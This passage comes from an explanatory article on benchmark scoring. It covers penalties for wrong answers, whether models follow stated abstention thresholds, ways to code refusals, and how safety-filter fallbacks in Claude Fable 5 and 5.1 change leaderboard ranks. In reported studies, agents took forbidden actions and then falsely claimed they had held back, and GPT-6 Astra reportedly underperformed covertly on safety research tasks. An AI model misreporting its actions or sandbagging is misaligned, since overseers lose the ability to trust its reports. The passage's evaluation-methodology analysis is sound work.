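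Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. That is 9 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones, so the two models would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 8 points at the penalty Artificial Analysis uses (L = 1), but Fable 5.1 would lead by about 4 at the exam penalty of 1/3.

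The first version of the test gives an even closer case. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, against 65.4% and 63.6% for the older Fable 5. This means Fable 5.1 got 23.8% of all questions wrong and Fable 5 got 22.0% wrong. The newer model's shares of right and wrong answers were both 1.8 points higher, so the crossover is almost exactly 1, the penalty Artificial Analysis uses, and the two models tied. Anyone who would penalize errors less than that should prefer Fable 5.1 on this test, and anyone who would penalize them more should prefer Fable 5.

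#### Two separate parts in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' composite ranking, the Intelligence Index, uses AA-Omniscience's accuracy and non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) instead of its net score. In version 5.0.1, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate for 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each counted for 6.25% in version 4.0, from January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The weights changed to 8% and 4% in version 4.1 in June, and to 10% and 5% in version 4.2 in September.

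Artificial Analysis does not appear to have published a reason for the split. One practical advantage is that both parts run from 0 to 100%, like most other scores in the index, whereas the net score can be negative. Giving accuracy twice the weight also limits how much a model can gain by declining to answer. A model that declines every question has a perfect non-hallucination rate, which now earns it a third of the points available for AA-Omniscience, down from half under equal weights.

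Those points can matter a lot for a small model. MiniCPM5-1B scored 17.9 on the Intelligence Index in May 2026, under the equal weights. If the non-hallucination rate counted then as it does now, the model's rate of 99% contributed 6.2 points, over a third of its total. Its predecessor, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, scored 12.7. That model had an AA-Omniscience index of −85, so its non-hallucination rate can't have been much above 15%, which would have contributed about 1 point. The difference between the two contributions, about 5.2 points, is as large as the newer model's whole lead.

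The split has a stranger effect at the top of the table. Out of every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 got 672 right and 238 wrong on the first version of the test, and 90 were declined or only partly right. With today's weights it would earn

10 × 0.672 + 5 × (1 − 238/328) = 8.09 points

Now suppose that it answered 10 of its declined questions correctly and changed nothing else. It would earn

10 × 0.682 + 5 × (1 − 238/318) = 8.08 points

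Ten more right answers with no new errors lower the score slightly, when they should raise it. The hallucination rate's denominator excludes right answers, so the rate rises when a model gets more questions right and its number of errors stays the same. With weights of two to one, the score falls this way for any model whose hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions it failed to get right.

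The same feature affects comparisons between successive models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. Accuracy then had a weight of 0.08 and hallucination rate a weight of 0.04, so each change was worth 0.56 points and the two cancelled out. On the net score, Opus 5 would have beaten Opus 4.8 if Opus 4.8 answered more than 25% of the questions correctly.

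A simple fix would be to replace the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly. Ten points for accuracy and five for avoiding errors would then mean a fixed penalty of L = 0.5 and a threshold of one in three for every model.

### Who should set the penalty

L is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both measured relative to declining to answer. Suppose a right answer from a customer-service bot saves a company 5 dollars of staff time, and a wrong one costs it 15 dollars in complaints and refunds. The company's L is 3, so the bot should pass a question on to a person unless it is at least 75% sure. A programmer whose tests catch every failed attempt loses little from an error and can set L close to 0. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) makes a similar distinction between making up facts, which models should never do, and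 attempting code that might not work, which can still be useful.

The organiser of a general leaderboard can't know how serious a wrong answer is for each reader. The best it can do is publish how many items each model got right, got wrong and declined, so that readers can apply their own penalty. Ravikumar argues for this three-way scoring, reported alongside the rate of declined answers and measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The three counts take up little space and are enough to decide many comparisons, because a model with fewer right answers and more wrong ones than another scores lower whatever the penalty.

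A leaderboard still needs a default L to sort its table. The organiser should choose it before seeing the results, without input from the developers of the ranked models. In the example with models A and B, A's developer would argue for any penalty below 0.2 and B's for any penalty above it. L = 1 is easy to explain, but there is no other reason to prefer it. It means that one false answer cancels the benefit of one true answer, which is too harsh for brainstorming and far too lenient for drug doses.

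A single test can also cover several penalties by having the model state its confidence. *Check The Scoreboard* includes an exam scheme called confidence-based marking. A low-confidence answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a medium one scores 2 or −2, and a high one scores 3 or −6. If the model has probability p of being right, the average scores are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6, so medium confidence gives the highest average when p is between 67% and 80%, and high confidence does when p is above 80%.

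It's also possible to average over every threshold from 0 to 100%. Take the version of the rule in which declining earns t, and assume that a model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. Its average mark on an item is then q + (1 − q²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong. Over a whole test this comes to

(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2

where the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Nobody has to pick an L, although giving equal weight to every threshold is itself a choice, and many users care only about the high ones.

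Errors in the answer key limit how high L can sensibly go. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues (2025) that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions. Suppose each error causes the grader to mark a right answer wrong. A model that answers every question correctly would then be marked right on 93.5% of them and, at L = 9, would score 93.5 − 9 × 6.5 = 35. At L = 19 it would score −30 and would do better to decline the whole test. Organisers need a far more reliable answer key before they set a penalty meant for medicine or law.

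Readers who apply their own L to published counts should also remember that the counts come from one set of instructions. A model that answered at 60% confidence when the penalty for an error was one point might have declined if the penalty had been nine. Recalculating the score changes the penalty but not the model's decisions about whether to answer. To rank models for a use in which L is 9, the tester should state that penalty in the prompt and run the test again.

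## Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

Stating a penalty in the prompt is only useful if models act on it. In the experiments so far, some large models decline to answer more often as the penalty rises, though still not often enough. Other large models and most small ones barely respond to its size.

### Open rubrics

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule next to each question, which they call an open rubric. They compare it to an exam in which students know the penalty for a wrong answer and guess accordingly. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

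Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using the version of the penalty rule in which a declined answer earns t. At t = 0.75, for example, the models were told to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, and that abstaining would count as 75% correct. At t = 0, they were told to give a best guess every time.

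They ran each model alone and then with a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. If they agree, the first answer stands, and if they don't, the reply becomes "I don't know". The table gives the average score without the check and then with it, on the scale where a wrong answer costs L:

| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
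|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no scoring rule stated, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its accuracy also fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave the check out. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties in the study (0, 1, 3 and 9).

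This result comes partly from the design, because for the stated rule at L = 0, Kalai and colleagues changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore doesn't show that declining no longer lowers accuracy. The second column also shows that the original check can raise the score under a penalty even if the model isn't told about the penalty. On Gemini's figures, it does so at any L above 10/19, or about 0.5.

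Stating the rule did change the models' answers, though. At L = 1 and without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt included the rule, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second and Grok 4 last when the penalty was hidden, and they swapped places when it was stated.

Two smaller OpenAI models show the same effect under plain accuracy. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%. But o4-mini got 77% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 21% wrong and declined to answer 63%. When both were told to guess every time, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. o4-mini had ranked higher at first only because it guessed more often.

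Without the check, all four frontier models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. The models generally declined more questions as t rose, but a negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

### One added line against the threshold

A model can decline to answer more often without following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the two behaviors by giving 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) the wording from the Nature study. The checkpoints had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from four families of open models: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

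On 500 trivia questions with t = 0.75, the checkpoints declined 20% on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt, the average rose to 91%. This increase doesn't show that the models became more careful, because they declined slightly less often when wrong answers carried a larger penalty. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of declined answers by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

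Models already declining 93% of questions at t = 0.5 had little room to decline more, which may explain the result with the added line but not the result without it, where they had plenty of room. Moon also tested four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and raising t changed those rates by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also used a monotonicity test, which needs neither an answer key nor a measure of the model's confidence. Suppose a model declines a question at t = 0.5. If it is following the rule, it has put its chance of being right below 50%, so it must also decline at 0.75 and 0.9. If it answers at 0.9, at least one of the two decisions broke the rule. Without the "I abstain" line, an average of 13.5% of the questions had such a reversal, with a range of 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. Some reversals could be noise, and the stated threshold might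 itself shift a model's confidence. A model that declines every question also passes the test, so passing is weak evidence that a model follows the rule.

Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to submit the answer. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. For some of them, their own assessment of the answer affected the decision about as much as the stated probability did, which makes the result harder to interpret for those families. But OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability and still hardly used the threshold.

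### Larger models

Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better. The evidence on larger models is divided.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer up to 100 points, where answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The share of questions the models declined barely changed as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

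A reward for declining seems to influence models more than a penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so answering had the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. The model declined 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points moved the confidence threshold to 99.4%, but the model still declined only 47% of those questions. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points instead increased the share to 78%. Under that rule the model should have declined everything, because a right answer earned only 1 point, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

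Zong and colleagues also found large effects from wording that doesn't mention points. When the prompt asked models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 97% to 29%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from almost 100% to 70%, and Llama 3 8B's from 96% to 0.2%. Adding such a sentence to every model's prompt on a leaderboard can therefore lower some models' answer rates far more than others'.

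*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can use a stated confidence threshold. The researchers turned SimpleQA into a four-option test and told GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma 3 27B to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose and less often when they were more confident. The researchers also strengthened or weakened Gemma's internal confidence signal, which moved the share of questions it declined between 7% and 66.5%.

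Even here, the models followed the rule only loosely. Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right. The prompt that worked on the other models failed on Gemma, which declined under 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most declined answers at a threshold of 100%. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model can follow a threshold at all, but a leaderboard that chose the best wording for each model would give some of them extra help.

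Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested penalties for wrong answers on multiple-choice maths questions with the right answer removed. A right answer would have earned 4 points and declining earned 0, so declining was always the best choice. Of the questions each model had solved in every run when the right option was present, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 13.1% with a half-point penalty, 12.8% with a 1-point penalty and 13.2% with a 2-point penalty. With the 1-point penalty, GPT-5 did so on 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

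The prompt's wording again mattered more. These figures come from a prompt that explicitly told models to abstain if no option was valid. When the prompt gave only the penalty, GPT-5-mini's rate was 23.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 9.1% to 31.2%.

However, the flat response to the penalty is weak evidence that the models ignored it. With 4 points for a right answer, the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 11%, 20% and 33%. A model following the rule should have answered at all three penalties if it wrongly thought an option was probably right, and declined at all three if it saw that no option was right.

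### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models don't apply the threshold t reliably, the tester can apply it for them. The tester collects an answer to every question, estimates each answer's chance of being right, and counts the answer as declined if the estimate is below t. Raising t then never increases the answer rate.

A good estimate is hard to get. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the confidence that models stated in words. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models, but all ten still scored lower than if they had declined every question. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, stated an average confidence of 85%, although it failed most of the questions.

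Moon used a calibrated estimate. In a fresh chat, the model judges whether its proposed answer is true or false, and the tester records the probability it gives to "true". This raw probability is usually unreliable, so the tester uses questions with known answers to work out how often answers with a given probability are right. With calibration questions from the same datasets as the test, the 12 checkpoints answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. On the scale where declining earns t, this method beat the "I abstain" line by 0.067 points per question at t = 0.5, but by less than 0.01 at the higher thresholds.

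The method can fail on questions unlike those it was calibrated on. Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, which covers general trivia, and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, it let through answers to 29% of the questions and scored below a model that always declines. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it declined too often, which did less harm.

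*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with Qwen3-14B. A filter calibrated on TriviaQA did better on that dataset than declining every question, with 23% of the released answers wrong. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, 64% of the released answers were wrong, and the filter did worse than declining every question. Some of those answers were correct but in a form the automatic grader didn't accept, so the true drop is probably smaller.

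The model itself was also trained with penalties stated in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered its answer rate on TriviaQA by only 2.0 points. The rate fell by 2.2 points in a version whose training rewards ignored the stated threshold, so matching the rewards to the threshold didn't make the model more responsive to it.

A leaderboard that uses an outside threshold needs calibration questions that resemble the test. In one of Moon's trials with OLMo 3, 100 questions were too few to beat always declining at t = 0.75, but 200 were enough. The resulting score also measures the model and the tester's filter together, so it doesn't show how well the model decides for itself whether to answer.

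### Which exam schemes reorder models

A scoring rule that hardly changes the ranking may not be worth the trouble. *Check The Scoreboard* compared the exam penalty and five other exam schemes with plain accuracy. Since any new prompt can shuffle a ranking a little, it also tested plain accuracy with small changes to the prompt. These are the rank correlations with ordinary plain accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions:

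| Scheme | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, options numbered instead of lettered | 0.98 |
| Plain accuracy, options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking (penalty for wrong answers) | 0.94 |
| Plain accuracy, instructions rephrased | 0.93 |
| A probability for every option | 0.86 |
| Answering until correct | 0.86 |
| Eliminating wrong options | 0.80 |
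| Eliminating wrong options, with a penalty | 0.80 |

Negative marking and confidence-based marking changed the order no more than rephrasing the instructions did. For negative marking, the arithmetic explains why. If a model answers every question, has accuracy a, and loses 1/(k − 1) points for each error on questions with k options, its score is

a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) = (ka − 1)/(k − 1)

For models that never decline, the score rises in a straight line with accuracy, so it ranks them in the same order as accuracy does. Models rarely declined on ARC under this small penalty for wrong answers, but a larger penalty could still change their order.

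The other four schemes require a different kind of reply. In elimination, the model lists the options it judges wrong and loses all credit if it lists the right one. In answering until correct, it keeps trying after each wrong answer and gets less credit for each extra try. This scheme often produced the rankings closest to those on LLM Arena, where users vote on replies, but it uses much more input. On the hardest question set, the median input was about 46,000 tokens, compared with 1,600 for plain accuracy.

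Some of the reordering probably happened because models had trouble with the reply format. Llama 3.1 70B had 88.5% accuracy on ARC but scored zero when it had to give a probability for every option, and GLM-4.6 went from 96.6% accuracy to a score of 48.3 out of 100. Models this accurate would have lost far less if they had given sensible probabilities in the right format.

### Users who state no threshold

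The main objection to open rubrics is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this and add that open rubrics, unlike tests without a stated rule, can't measure whether a model infers on its own that a mistake about an elevator's weight limit matters more than a wrong guess at an acronym.

The objection is strong for a leaderboard that measures what ordinary users receive. Someone who asks Grok 4 a question without further instructions gets the behaviour that scored 0.02 at L = 1, not the behaviour that scored 0.22 with a stated rule. The objection is weaker for companies that build products on a model, because they can put a threshold in their own standing instructions.

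The tester can run the test both with and without a stated threshold. A model given no threshold still has a default one, which the tester can estimate. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to decline and a general warning to be careful, and found that it was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. That default suits uses where L is around 3.

### What to report

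Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The answer rate shows how often a model declines, and it should be reported with the exact prompt because one line in the prompt can change it by 70 points. Testing whether decisions respond to the threshold requires running the same questions at two or more thresholds, then publishing the answer rate at each and the share of questions with a reversal.

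For the third, Zong and colleagues ask the model for its best guess each time it declines to answer. They then calculate the share of all its wrong answers that it withheld and the share of all its right answers that it gave. The score is the sum of the two shares minus 1, which is 0 if the model declines at random and 1 if it declines exactly the questions it would have answered wrongly.

The model in the earlier example would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 20. It withholds 15 of its 30 wrong answers (50%) and gives 65 of its 70 right ones (93%), so it scores 0.43. In Zong and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini with the "I don't know" instruction withheld 88% of its wrong answers but gave only 47% of its right ones, so it scored 0.35. A prompt that combined points, stated confidence and principles about honesty raised its score to 0.44 and nearly doubled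 its answer rate.

These figures all depend on what counts as a declined answer. In Moon's main test without the "I abstain" line, the grading model counted about 20% of replies as declined, but in more than a third of those, the first sentence didn't make this clear. A simple program that searched first sentences for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no declined answers in three of the four model families. A leaderboard should therefore publish its rule for recognising a declined answer and check a sample of replies by hand.

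## Classifying and scoring refusals, blocked requests and fallback answers

A simple rule for recognising declined answers can be enough for trivia questions, where most non-answers amount to "I don't know". Tests in science, coding or office work produce more kinds of non-answer. A model may refuse because of its rules, a safety filter may cut it off, or an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) may stop without doing anything. If the tester records every non-answer as zero, the score mixes missing knowledge with policy choices and server faults, and readers can't separate them.

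### Six kinds of non-answer

| Code | What the tester sees | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The model replies that it lacks the knowledge or information | Declined answer |
| Refusal on policy grounds | The model itself declines, citing safety, the law or its rules | Declined answer, but with its own count |
| Blocked request | The API reports that a filter stopped the request or the reply | Depends on the purpose of the ranking |
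| Silent inaction | The run ends without the requested action or any explanation | Failure |
| Partial answer | The model does part of the task, or admits a gap and then answers anyway | Grade what it delivers and flag it |
| Technical failure | Server error, timeout or empty reply | Run it again |

"I don't know" and a policy refusal both score zero when wrong answers lose points, but they need separate counts because only the first depends on the model's confidence. A model that refuses to discuss a virus would refuse even if it were certain of the answer, so changing the penalty should not affect that refusal.

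The wording of a reply is often not enough to classify it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models on political speech in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Some refusals were very short and gave no reason, while others cited legal, policy or safety grounds. For blocked requests, the API's own record is more reliable. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how the institute's testing program, Inspect, handles Anthropic's filters. When a filter stops a request, the API returns a normal response with a refusal marker and, usually, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". By default, Inspect scores the item like any other, typically at zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can change a setting so that each refusal raises an error instead.

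Partial answers are hard to score under any scheme that only distinguishes answers from refusals. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared two systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports, and coded each reply as a clean refusal, a hedge or an answer. Ten of their 100 questions had no answer in the reports. The simpler system refused those, but it also refused about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. MARO, the more elaborate system, often hedged on the unanswerable ones. With only two codes, its score for spotting unanswerable questions would be high if hedges counted as refusals and low if they counted as answers. Ten questions are too few to show which system is better.

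Testers can reduce how often agents fail to act without saying so by giving them an explicit way to give up. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis gives the agent a separate tool for abandoning a task. The agent must give a reason, and it is told to use the tool only if the task is impossible, not merely difficult.

When a request fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times. It manually reviews any question that still fails, and withholds results if persistent API failures have affected them. If every available API for a proprietary model blocks a question, the model may lose points, though Artificial Analysis considers this effect immaterial.

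### How the coding moves ranks

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, a single changed detail, such as a missing name or a broken tool, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

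For the tasks on which the agent should hold back, Liu and colleagues checked the log for the forbidden action and had another model judge whether the reply declined or raised the problem. When a task asked only for a report, there was no action to check, so the reply alone decided. The results fall into four groups:

| | Declined or raised the problem | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | 59.9% | 17.8% |
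| Acted | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Only the top-left group counts as a success on tasks that call for an action. In the 17.8%, the agent did not act and did not say so. In the 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back, which is the most dangerous combination because a user might not check. A tester who read only the replies would give the agent credit for holding back. GPT-5.1 made this false claim in about one in ten of the runs where there was an action to withhold.

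Liu and colleagues then recalculated the scores with half and full credit for silent inaction:

| Credit for silent inaction | Rank correlation with headline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (headline) | 1 | 59.4% | 59.1% | 40.1% | 33.5% |
| Half | 0.958 | 67.0% | 61.6% | 51.4% | 45.5% |
| Full | 0.809 | 74.7% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 57.6% |

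With full credit, Claude Opus 4.7 drops from second place to fifth because it rarely stops without an explanation, and Gemini 3 Flash climbs from joint 13th to joint seventh. The changes are even larger on the tasks where the agent should hold back. Kimi K2.5's score on these tasks rises from 52.1% to 90.6%, which moves it from 13th place to first.

Kimi K2.5 probably does not deserve this. It also had the lowest score of the 17 models on tasks where it should have acted, 64%, so its silence was probably often a failure to get things done. That score rose to 81% when Liu and colleagues ran it in a different harness, or scaffold. They give silent inaction no credit because it leaves the user with nothing to act on, which seems right for a ranking of agents.

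The paper's decision to exclude 83 runs that ended without a usable reply is more debatable. The stated reason was that the agent had made no clear decision, but 77 of these runs had used up their turns. Every agent had a turn limit, so running out looks more like a failure of the agent than of the equipment. Counting all 83 as failures hardly changes the ranking (the correlation is 0.993), but it puts Opus 4.7 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 58.2% to 57.4%, though the two were already statistically tied.

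### What the filters did to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Fable 5 adds classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects, including distillation (training another model on Fable 5's replies).

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the response depended on how the tester accessed the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the API returned a refusal instead of an answer, unless the tester had enabled an option to retry the request on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, including the coding agent Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5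 with what Opus 4.8 wrote.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards, initially invisible, that limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions the initial version of these safeguards in an entry dated 11 June, two days after release. While the safeguards were hidden, a tester would have recorded their effect as ordinary failure. A model can also underperform of its own accord without disclosing it, as OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported of GPT-6 Astra, and no method of coding refusals would detect this.

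### Four evaluators, four policies

Artificial Analysis (2026) turned on the fallback and counted its answers in the score. Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of the best model from another company. The fallback rate averaged about 8%, but it varied by benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) separately reported that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% of the office tasks in GDPval-AA. Anthropic put the rate in ordinary use at under 5% of sessions.

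On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback scored 53%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46%. If Opus 4.8 also got 46% of the fallback questions right, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still lead with about 49% without those points. But if Opus 4.8 got all the fallback questions right, Fable 5's own share would be only 44%, below Opus 4.8's score. We can't tell from the blended score alone which case is closer to the truth.

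**Publishing two scores.** Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, also ran Fable 5 with the fallback because the model often refused biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It then calculated a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's composite score, barely changed, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, the model fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place.

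The index barely changed because it mostly covers finance, coding, legal and tax work, where the filters have little to block. How much a filter lowers a model's ranking therefore depends heavily on which tests the organisers chose.

The filter caused almost all of Fable 5's drop to 94th place. The difference between the two GPQA scores, 37.6 points, is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in place of Fable 5, or about 40% of all the right answers in the blend. One model or the other answered another 6.8% of the questions incorrectly. Opus 4.8 must therefore have handled between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test, which leaves Fable 5 with between 55.6% and 62.4%. Since Fable 5 earned 55.56 points on its part, it answered at least 89% of those questions correctly.

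**Separating the tasks.** Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code. Its organisers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, with Opus 4.8 taking over partway through. They compared models once on the "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 had completed by itself, and once on everything:

| | Untouched tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 23.8% | 24.0% |
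| Fable 5 (in Claude Code) | 22.8% | 22.0% |

Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% in the untouched comparison, so Fable 5 was clearly better than the model that replaced it. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 and 22.8% on tasks that didn't. If 35% of tasks had switched, the overall rate would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%. The published overall rate is 22.0%, which implies that only about 15% switched. The figures may cover different sets of tasks.

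ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rule conflicts with its requirement that providers keep none of the test data. This decision protects the benchmark for all future models, but it leaves Fable 5 without a score, and a composite ranking has to account for the missing result.

### One run, three scores

The scoring policies differ by simple arithmetic. Let f be the share of tasks on which the filter intervened, u the model's score on the tasks it did by itself, and b the score on the tasks where a fallback model helped. Then

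- no credit for blocked tasks: (1 − f) × u
- fallback answers count: (1 − f) × u + f × b
- untouched tasks only: u

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed enough figures to work out all three. It used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and again published paired scores. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so the last column follows from the others:

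| Fable 5.1 | Tasks with fallback | No credit | Fallback counts | Untouched only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), the same run can score 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on the scoring policy. None of these scores measures what the model could do without a filter. Without one, it would score 10.7% if it failed every task that the filter had interrupted and 85.1% if it solved them all. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out tasks on a computer's command line, the corresponding range is 79.0% to 87.6%, so the choice of policy matters much less, though it can still change the order of close competitors.

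Vals AI (2026) also tested Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July and which has filters too. With Opus 4.8 as a fallback, it scored 84.64% on Terminal-Bench, or 81.27% if fallback-assisted tasks count as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore leads Opus 5 by 0.4 points with fallback answers and trails it by 2.2 points without them. Both gaps are small for a test of this size, but the scoring rule changes which of the two models ranks higher on a leaderboard.

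Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) listed Fable 5.2 first on the Vals Index on 16 November with 71.31%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 70.85% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.45%. By 25 November, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) had Fable 5.2 at 70.1%, Sonnet 5.5 at 69.4% and the new Gemini 4 Neon at 69.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the index fell by 1.02 points, from 67.87% to 66.85%, when fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.2's leads are all smaller than that, so it would not be first on either date if its score fell as much and its rivals' scores stayed the same.

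Fallback rates from different testers are hard to compare. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models supplied about 4% of the output tokens in its index, on which the model scored 66. The earlier figure of 8% for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that the filters became half as strict. If the main model works for a long time and a fallback model then writes one short answer, the fallback counts as a whole task but very few tokens.

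### The same filter in a different harness

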